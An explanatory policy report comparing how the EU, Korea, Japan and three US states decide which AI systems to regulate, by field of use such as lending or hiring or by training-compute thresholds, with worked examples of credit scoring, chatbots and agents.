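# How national AI laws decide what to regulate: by field of use or by model capability

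## What the laws classify and where they stand

Legislators have mostly used two methods to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems to regulate. They sort systems by the field in which people use them, such as lending, hiring or health care, or by how powerful the underlying model is, which they usually judge by the amount of computing used to train it. The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act use both methods. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois cover only the most powerful models, and Japan's AI Promotion Act has no regulated classes.

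A bank might score loan applicants with a small program trained on past loans. The program can keep a family from getting a mortgage, but scoring applicants is all it can do. By contrast, Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic gave to a restricted group of users in April 2026, could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In response, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, which the second Trump administration had not done before.

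A rule based on use covers the credit-scoring program, since the EU and Korea both list lending as a sensitive field. It largely misses Mythos, because finding software flaws is on neither list and a general-purpose model belongs to no particular field. A rule based on capability would leave out the credit-scoring program. Suppose the program is a small neural network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, and the bank trains it with 100 passes over a million past loans. That takes roughly 6 × 10^12 arithmetic operations. The threshold in the US state laws is 10^26, more than ten trillion times as many. Those laws cover a flaw-finding model once its developer has used that much computation to train it, whatever customers then do with it.

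### Systems, models and the companies behind them

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A system is the working product around the model, including its screens, data connections and instructions. One model can be part of thousands of systems. Laws that sort by use mostly regulate systems, because a use, such as scoring loan applicants, belongs to a particular system. Training compute is a property of the model, so laws that sort by capability mostly regulate models.

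The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many products. American legislators use "foundation model" for nearly the same thing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

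The EU divides responsibility between a provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses a system in its professional work. If the bank buys its scoring program from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the program itself, it is both. With a large model, one company may train the model, another may turn it into a product, and the bank may then use that product.

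The same terms mean different things in different laws. Korea regulates two groups of "AI business operators", as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* translates the term. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim calls them AI developers and AI deployers, but a Korean "deployer" is a company that offers products or services built on someone else's AI, which is closer to one kind of EU provider. In New York and Illinois, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, so the deploying company is normally the one that trained it. These state laws bind only developers, so a bank that merely uses a frontier model has no duties under them.

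### Why training compute stands in for capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the 10^26 in Korean and American law.

Legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm whatever a company sells the product for, such as expert help with weapons or autonomous hacking. Compute tracks ability well enough to be a useful proxy. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and model size. More practical abilities, such as writing code, have tended to improve as that error falls, though less smoothly.

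Timing probably matters as much as the correlation. Evaluators can test an ability only in a model that exists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it begins. New York uses this in its definition of a frontier developer, which includes a company that has only started training if it "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The amount of compute is also easier to check than a judgement about danger, and because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and small firms without listing them.

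Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capability. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce models with quite different capabilities, and better training methods keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### How the two approaches arose

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modeled it on European product-safety law, in which a supplier declares what a product is for and the duties depend on that intended purpose. The proposal would ban a few practices and set strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed fields and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Other systems would face light transparency duties or none. This was a reasonable way to classify the AI products of the time, since most of them did one job.

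ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit the list of fields in the EU's draft AI Act. The same model could draft a letter, rank job applicants or write a program, and OpenAI had not declared any of these as its purpose. In 2023, as CSIS recounts, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models". Negotiators kept the list and added separate duties for general-purpose AI models. They also created a higher tier for models with systemic risk, with a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in it. The compute threshold was therefore a late addition to a law designed around fields of use.

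The American approach began with compute. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, required companies to tell the federal government about their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The order described these models partly by their dangerous capabilities, but it set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace these thresholds with better technical conditions.

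President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's legislature had already used the order's 10^26 threshold in S.B. 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and used it again in S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later. The New York act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both use the order's wording to define a frontier model, by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Korea's government adopted 10^26 as one of several conditions for high-performance AI, its class for the most powerful systems. Four of the six laws therefore use the order's interim threshold, although nobody had presented it as the point at which models become dangerous.

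The United States still has no binding federal equivalent. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service describes the order's oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

### The laws in December 2026

In the table below, high-impact AI is Korea's class for systems in listed fields that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Korea also has a class for generative AI, which carries duties to tell users that they are dealing with AI or its output. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has yearly revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

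| Law | In force | Who must comply | Classes used | Top penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages up to August 2028 | Mainly providers and deployers | Banned practices; high-risk AI systems; general-purpose AI models; models with systemic risk | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
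| Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it | High-impact AI; generative AI; high-performance AI | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 4 June 2025; in full since 1 September 2025 | Businesses, under a general duty to cooperate with the government | None | None |
| California, S.B. 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Frontier model; large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
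| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU's entry is the most likely to mislead, because the AI Act has been in force for more than two years but its central duties do not yet apply. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the listed fields were to comply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. The new deadline for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set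 up enforcement authorities.

The delay also increases the number of systems that can avoid the high-risk duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the supplier may keep selling units of the same type and model. For example, a software firm that launches a credit-scoring program in November 2027 can keep supplying it unchanged to private banks without meeting the duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

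The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. The bans are also in force. Most date from February 2025, and on 2 December 2026 the EU added prohibitions on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. But the EU has postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, around which the Commission designed the Act. The bank's program is therefore not yet subject to high-risk duties, while the developer of a new model above 10^25 FLOP already has many duties to meet.

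The duties in Korea's AI Basic Act have applied since 22 January 2026, but the government is holding back on enforcement. When the Ministry of Science and ICT released its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* for comment in November 2025, it promised at least a year without administrative fines. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms this and adds that the ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The grace period will last until at least January 2027.

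Even after that, the fines are small. The law firm Cooley, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), lists the grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about the use of AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Neglecting safety duties is not on that list, so a company that does so would seem to risk a fine only if it ignores an order to fix the problem. The order is a stronger tool than the fine, because the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative if they pass 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI-service revenue, or a million average daily users in Korea.

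Of the three American state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote it almost at once. The replacement text became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and set the act to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

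From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. From 1 January 2028, it must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* points out that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The firm regards the three states' acts together as a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models in every state. That seems right for the definitions, which are nearly identical, but less so for enforcement, which each state assigns to different agencies.

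Under the state laws, smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents, but only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. Those penalties are modest. A first violation in New York or Illinois costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger companies. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

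## Checking a use against the lists of sensitive fields in the EU and Korea

EU and Korean law both start from what people use a system for. A software firm that wants to know whether the strict duties apply to its credit-scoring program compares the program's use with a legal list of fields. In the EU, the firm must also check whether the duties apply separately through product-safety law, and it may be able to claim an exemption for minor tasks. In Korea, it must judge how serious the program's effects could be, and it can ask the ministry to confirm its conclusion.

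Article 6 of the AI Act contains the EU test. The most detailed explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for public comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means, but providers and the national authorities that supervise them will probably start from the Commission's examples.

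### AI in products that already need a safety check

Annex I of the AI Act lists European product laws that require manufacturers of lifts, medical devices and many other goods to show that their products are safe. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law also requires an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

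The European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component in its 2026 amendments because legislators thought the old wording could cover too many systems. A component now counts if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, efficiency, automation or ordinary quality control does not count.

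In an office lift, a program that detects a person standing between the closing doors is a safety component. A program that learns when people arrive and sends the lift down to meet them is not, because it only improves the service. But the exemption for convenience functions does not apply if a malfunction would endanger health and safety, so the scheduling program would also be a safety component if an error in it could set the lift moving with the doors open.

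The amendments also leave out products that need outside assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference. They move machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, so the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Safety AI in an industrial robot will therefore face similar requirements under machinery law.

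Some product laws let a manufacturer follow official technical standards instead of going to an outside assessor. Legislators confirmed that a manufacturer keeps this choice when it builds a high-risk AI system into a product, if it also follows standards covering the AI requirements.

The bank's credit-scoring program is not part of a regulated product, so its classification depends on the AI Act's domain list instead.

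### The eight fields of Annex III

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight fields: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Each field contains a few specific uses, which the European Commission treats as an exhaustive list, so belonging to a field does not by itself make a system high-risk. In education, for instance, the uses are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the level of education that suits them, and watching for prohibited behaviour such as cheating. A program that draws up school timetables is in the field of education but matches none of these uses.

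The provider's intended purpose decides whether a system matches a listed use. The European Commission determines that purpose from the instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements together. A firm whose brochure shows recruiters using its product cannot avoid the hiring category by excluding hiring in its terms of service. Buyers can also change a system's class. If a bank buys a program for sorting customers into marketing groups and uses it to score loan applicants, the bank has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

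A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk classification, so a provider cannot use it to avoid that classification.

In lending, small differences in what a program does can determine whether it is covered. The listed use is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establishing their credit score. A program is outside the list if it scores only companies, mainly detects forged documents, values a house offered as security, or watches existing loans for early signs of default. A program that only sets interest rates is also outside the list, even if it takes a credit score as an input, but one that scores the applicant and sets the rate in a single process is covered.

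The score must also affect access to something essential. The Commission counts mortgages, ordinary loans, overdrafts and credit-card limits as essential, along with housing, electricity and telecommunications. It excludes margin trading, in which a client borrows against securities, as well as premium credit cards and special loans such as those for holidays. A program sold for both mortgages and holiday loans is high-risk, and a firm that claims to serve only non-essential credit must be able to demonstrate this to the authorities. The entry is meant to protect people's access to things they need, so it leaves out holiday loans even though they can also ruin a borrower.

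Insurance has a similar boundary. The EU list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, in which the Commission includes private long-term care cover and some personal pensions. It does not cover car or home insurance. It also excludes handling claims under a health policy, even though a rejected claim can cost a patient more than a higher premium would.

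### The exemption for minor tasks

Even a system that matches a listed use may escape the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), the provider can exempt it if the system does at least one of four minor kinds of work:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for qualifies. One that scores or ranks the applications does not, and neither does one that labels documents as more or less useful.
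- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text or flagging contradictions, without changing the outcome for anyone affected.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher who has begun to grade unusually harshly. A person must properly review what it finds before anyone changes a decision.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply. It may not recommend an outcome in the case itself.

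All four exemptions cover systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission reads them narrowly and accepts no other grounds, so a provider cannot argue more generally that its product is harmless. A provider also cannot split a decision-making system into small modules and exempt each one. If the modules together influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as a single system, and it applies the same rule to groups of AI agents that work together.

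A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. A customs program that rates the risk of a shipment from its route and contents does not profile anyone. Spotting departures from an employer's usual hiring pattern would normally qualify as a minor task, but a program that does so by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics profiles them and loses the exemption.

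This exception matters a great deal in finance. In *Essential Services Spotlight*, the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald expects many systems that assess creditworthiness to count as profiling. The bank's program very likely would too, since predicting whether a particular person will repay means evaluating that person's economic situation.

### The provider's own assessment and the register

Providers classify their own systems, without advance approval from any authority. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before it puts the system on the market. The document must describe the system's intended purpose, name the listed use it matches, and explain which of the four conditions applies and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

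In 2026 the European Union kept the registration duty but removed two entries from the form: the list of countries where the system is on sale and the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on, but can no longer read a summary of its reasoning. National authorities can request the full assessment. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to get around the rules, they can fine the provider and order it to comply.

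A larger gap in the register is that it covers only systems that match a listed use and then claim the exemption. A provider that decides its product matches no listed use does not have to register it or, under this procedure, document its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check a claimed exemption more easily than a provider's judgement that its product is not on the list.

The European Commission must review the list every year. It can add uses to the eight fields without new legislation and, under stricter conditions, remove them. Adding a ninth field would take an amendment by the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

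### How Korea combines field and seriousness

Under Article 2(4) of Korea's AI Basic Act, an AI system is high-impact if it belongs to a listed field and can seriously affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists the fields in the ministry's September 2025 draft guideline: energy, drinking water, health care and medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometrics in criminal investigation and arrest, recruitment and loan screening, transport, public services, and primary and secondary education. The act also lets the government add fields by presidential decree.

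Korea's second condition requires a company whose field is on the list to judge how seriously its own system could harm someone. EU legislators made that judgement in advance when they chose which uses to list, so a provider whose system matches a listed use only has to check whether an exemption applies.

The company makes this assessment before it offers the product. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) calls this step a "prior review", after which an operator that is still unsure may send the Minister of Science and ICT a description of the service and ask for a ruling. The EU has no equivalent procedure, but providers there can put questions to a help desk or their national authority.

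The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, described how the ministry planned to handle these requests under its 2025 draft decree. Officials would consider the field, the severity and frequency of possible harm, the company's own review and the advice of an expert committee. They would have 30 days to answer, or 60 in complicated cases. A company that disagreed could ask for a second decision within ten days, and the minister would consult the experts and reply within another 30 days. According to Baker Botts, courts would make the final decision in any dispute.

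If the answer is yes, the operator must run a risk-management plan, prepare explanations of the system's results, protect users, put named people in charge of supervising the system, and keep records for five years. The EU imposes broadly similar duties for high-risk systems. The ministry's classification guidelines interpret the law but are not binding, as the American lawyer Andrew Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

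Human involvement in a decision has no bearing on whether a system matches a listed use in the EU, but in Korea it can affect the classification without settling it. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"), by the ZDNet Korea reporter Kim Dong-won (2026), covers a seminar on 16 November 2026 where Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, discussed the problem. Kang said that if an employee consults an AI score before choosing an applicant or approving a loan, someone must establish how much the score influenced the result. Kang wants clearer criteria for such cases. Currently, a bank whose staff nearly always follow the score and one whose staff often overrule it might classify the same program differently.

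### The two lists side by side

The table compares Annex III and the EU's product-safety route with the fields in the Korean draft guideline.

| Field | EU | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water | Energy and drinking water |
| Nuclear facilities | No separate entry | Listed |
| Transport | Safety components in road traffic; some vehicles through product law | Listed |
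| Critical digital infrastructure | Listed | Not listed |
| Health care | No general entry; medical devices through product law; emergency calls, emergency patient triage and health insurance in Annex III | Health care and medical devices |
| Education | All levels, including universities and vocational training | Primary and secondary |
| Employment | Recruitment and management of workers | Recruitment; other personnel decisions unclear |
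| Lending | Creditworthiness of individuals | Loan screening |
| Insurance | Life and health | Unclear |
| Public services | Eligibility for essential benefits and services | Listed |
| Policing | Remote biometric identification, lie detectors, evaluating evidence, profiling and other uses | Biometrics in investigation and arrest |
| Biometrics outside policing | Remote identification, sensitive categorisation, emotion recognition | No separate entry |
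| Migration and borders | Listed | No separate entry |
| Courts and elections | Listed | Not listed |

Only the EU's list includes migration, courts, elections, digital infrastructure, higher education and biometric uses outside policing, although some Korean border decisions might still count as public services. Korea's list has entries for nuclear facilities and for health care as a whole, which the EU's lacks. A program that reads hospital scans for signs of disease may therefore fall under Korea's health-care entry. Reading scans is not a listed use in the EU, so the program's class there would depend on whether it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

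The EU list focuses more on the state's power over individuals, with three of its eight fields covering police, borders, and courts and elections. More of Korea's list covers physical services whose failure could injure people. Neither list has an entry for dangerous capabilities.

### Loan screening under both laws

Under the EU test, the bank's credit-scoring program is clearly high-risk because estimating whether individuals will repay mortgages is a listed use. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply because the program profiles people. Having a loan officer make the final decision does not change the classification. The AI Act would still apply if the bank built the program itself, because it also covers companies that put a system into service for their own use.

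The Korean result depends much more on who built the program and who uses it. Loan screening is a named field, and a refused mortgage can plausibly have a serious effect on a person's rights. A software firm that builds the program and sells it to banks is an AI developer, so it must carry out the review and will probably conclude that its product is high-impact.

The bank's own position is less certain because the law defines both developers and deployers by what they provide. In the translation that CCIA quotes, an AI developer is a person who "develops and provides artificial intelligence", and a deployer "provides" AI products or services using a developer's AI. A bank that screens borrowers with a program it built provides them with loans. According to Kim, Kang warned that such a financial company could argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer, since it uses the AI only internally.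 It would then have no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and applicants who do not know this cannot easily challenge the result or seek redress.

Kang said only that the wording leaves room to argue that internal AI is exempt, and that legislators should close that gap. One of Shin & Kim's examples gives some support to the opposite reading. In it, a company that develops its own generative AI and "provides loan screening services" with it is treated as both developer and deployer, and as a provider of high-impact AI. But the example assumes that the company provides a screening service, which a bank making the argument Kang describes would deny.

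Applicants may also not receive the notice because the decree waives the duty to announce high-impact AI where an operator uses it solely for internal business purposes. A bank that accepts that it is an AI operator might still claim this waiver by arguing that only its own staff see the score. A narrower reading would fit the purpose of the duty better, with work that decides a customer's application not counted as purely internal.

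Colorado's legislators avoided the problem in their 2024 AI act, which regulated AI by its use. Eichen places the act alongside the EU's as a forerunner of Korea's. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A company that used such a system was a deployer, so a bank could not have escaped the act by saying that it offered customers only a loan. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 to gain time to renegotiate it. The 2024 text therefore illustrates the method but may not reflect the duties now in force in Colorado.

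### Are the lists too broad or too narrow?

Industry groups say that Korea's test covers too many systems. In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA argued that only systems intended for high-risk settings should count, since otherwise a developer's product might be classified because of how a customer used it. The group wanted customers that substantially modify a system for a sensitive use to take on the duties themselves. It also objected to waiting up to 90 days for a ruling, and asked for a 15-day answer in clear cases or protection from liability while a company waits.

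Small companies have a related complaint. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the act applies to domestic firms of every size, although small ones often have no lawyers to do the review. In a survey by the Korean group Startup Alliance in December 2025, a month before the rules took effect, 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. This is good evidence that the rules were hard to prepare for, but it does not show that the list covers the wrong systems.

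The Korean government has partly accepted the criticism. On 6 November 2026, its National AI Strategy Committee approved principles for future AI legislation. Under these principles, regulation of companies should focus on clarifying existing standards rather than adding duties. Kim Dong-won reported the decision in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation to put amending existing laws first").

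EU legislators conceded a similar point when they narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Commission defends the list of fields by saying that it names particular uses and does not cover most systems in each field. The Commission also cites an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the act. That estimate dates from the drafting of the original proposal, before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's market.

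According to Lee, civil-society groups make the opposite complaint, that Korea's act does too little to protect people from AI risks, and the national human rights commission has warned that the decree is unclear and will probably create gaps and loopholes as a result. Kang's examples show where these could be. An AI system that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically can cause a customer serious financial harm, but Korean companies cannot tell whether either use is high-impact. The act's entry for recruitment and loan screening also covers similar judgements that seriously affect a person's rights and duties, but nobody has said clearly how similar they must be.

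The EU's list is clearer than Korea's, though not necessarily more protective. It includes pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance. Automated investing also appears to be outside the list, because the Commission does not regard buying shares as an essential service.

Defenders of short lists reply that governments can extend them. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, and Korea's committee promises to legislate rapidly if AI misuse creates a real threat to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because it commits the government to act only after the danger appears. Jung Jun-hwa of Korea's National Assembly Research Service, who spoke at the same seminar as Kang, gave a better argument for restraint. Kim reports that Jung wants officials to study a rule's social and economic effects before adding it,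 and not to regulate merely because they expect a problem.

Kang was asking for a line that companies can predict, not for every insurance or investment program to become high-impact. Some Korean companies are already considering a "medium-risk" group of their own, for services that could harm consumers but may fall outside the legal definition. This suggests that some of the dispute over breadth is about vagueness, which will lead cautious companies to treat too many systems as high-impact and less cautious ones to treat too few that way. The EU's closed list of uses reduces that uncertainty, but it produces some odd results, such as strict duties for a program that scores mortgage applicants and none for one that scores people who want to borrow for a holiday.

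## How lists of uses treat systems that have no single use

A list of uses works for a credit-scoring program because the supplier can state what the program is for, but the supplier of a chatbot or an AI agent often cannot. An agent answers questions and also takes actions, such as sending emails or running commands on a computer. An office worker might use the same agent to translate a letter, fix a spreadsheet and rank job applicants. Only the ranking is a listed use in the EU, and the supplier may never learn that it happened.

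The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use. A company that sells an assistant for any kind of office work has not specified a context. The assistant can be read either as having none of the listed purposes, which leaves the most flexible products off the list, or as having all of them, which makes almost every chatbot high-risk.

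### Allowing or excluding listed uses in the EU

The AI Act calls a system with no single use a general-purpose AI system. It must be built on a general-purpose AI model, and under *Recital 100* the finished system must itself be able to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT meets this definition, but a bank's help-desk assistant that runs on the same kind of model and can only look up opening hours does not.

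The European Union's *Recital 85* notes that a general-purpose system may be a high-risk system by itself or a component of one. Its provider therefore still has to compare it with the list of high-risk uses.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission adopts the second, broader reading. If a provider presents a system as suitable for many kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude the listed uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system is then high-risk. As with any other system, an exclusion in the terms of service does not count if the advertising contradicts it.

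This seems to conflict with the part of the Act that puts "reasonably foreseeable misuse" outside the intended purpose, but ranking applicants is a misuse only if the provider has ruled it out. A provider that sells a chatbot for every purpose has no basis for calling any ordinary office task a misuse.

Companies often ask lawyers whether ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is automatically high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) answers that the user decides on the specific use and so may take on the provider's duties. It adds that the draft guidelines in effect presume that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which it expects to "set a high bar" for suppliers. These two statements are compatible only if the supplier has clearly excluded the listed uses. Otherwise the supplier is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the customer is only its deployer.

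### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an organisation that has done no development can take over these duties by using an off-the-shelf generative tool for a high-risk purpose.

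It is less clear how much use it takes to change a product's purpose. A recruiter who pastes a few CVs into a chatbot may not have changed the purpose of the whole product, but an employer that makes the chatbot a standard step in hiring very likely has. In May 2026 the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain such cases.

Once the duties pass to a new provider, the original supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original supplier must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

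The table shows how these rules and the draft guidelines would probably apply to an employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants.

| What the supplier tells customers | Class when sold | Who has the provider's duties | Must the supplier help the employer become a compliant provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot suits any task, with no consistent exclusion of listed uses | High-risk | Supplier | Does not arise |
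| The terms exclude hiring, but the advertising shows recruiters using the chatbot | High-risk | Supplier | Does not arise |
| The chatbot is for drafting marketing copy, with no mention of high-risk uses | Not high-risk | Employer | Yes |
| All materials clearly rule out high-risk uses | Not high-risk | Employer | Probably not |

In the last row, the employer must document and test a system that it did not build, and the company that built it can refuse to share what it knows. An employer that notices this problem will probably stop using the chatbot for hiring, but one that does not will keep using it without meeting any of the duties. The supplier has little reason to look for such customers.

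Official standards have offered little help so far. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

A company that builds a high-risk product from other companies' parts must also have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other assistance it will receive. This applies, for example, to a start-up that builds hiring software on a purchased language model. The 2026 amendments added AI models to this rule by name. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, except those that supply open general-purpose models.

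CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) cautions that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles reflect. A hiring product may combine one company's model with another's search tool and a third's agent software, and each company may update its part without telling the others.

Supervision also depends on whether the same company built both the model and the system. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises providers that build both, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some public and financial bodies. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a start-up's hiring product built on an OpenAI model.

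### What the EU's guidance says about agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In its published answers to companies' questions, the European Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. An agent intended for a listed use is high-risk, and one that talks to people or generates content must meet transparency duties whatever its field. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

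The draft guidelines' rule against splitting up a high-risk system also covers groups of agents. The law firm Freshfields points to a narrow exception for components that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work, and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. Suppose one agent collects CVs, a second scores them, and a third books interview rooms. The room-booking agent could stay outside the high-risk class, but the collecting agent probably could not if it chose which CVs to pass on.

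The high-risk rules for agents still depend on a listed use, so the ability to do serious damage outside the eight fields does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

### Korea's separate rules for generative AI

Korea has a separate class for generative AI rather than trying to fit every general-purpose product into its list of fields. Eichen describes generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, images, video and other outputs by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. The law applies transparency duties to these systems in any field, and adds high-impact duties only when a system also meets the two conditions for high-impact AI.

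The transparency duties fall on the deployer, as Korean law defines the term, not on a company that only develops the model. The deployer must tell people in advance that the service uses AI, unless this is obvious, and must label what the system generates. The label can be visible or machine-readable, such as a watermark or hidden data in a file, but a machine-readable label must come with at least one notice that people can read.

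If users can download or share the output, the label must stay attached to it. Realistic fake images, sound and video always need a notice that people can perceive. The ministry's guidelines require videos to show a logo from beginning to end, although artistic works may use something less intrusive.

A company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer under the guidelines and takes on both sets of duties. The result resembles Article 25 in the EU, but Korea divides the work between developer and deployer much more evenly:

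| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Examines risks from design, data, training and testing | Examines risks from its own users, connections to other systems and likely misuse |
| Explaining results | Documents how the system works and makes explanation technically possible | Decides who receives an explanation, when and how, and publishes the main points |
| Protecting users | Builds in safety features and defences against attack | Tests the system where people will use it, limits its functions and handles complaints |
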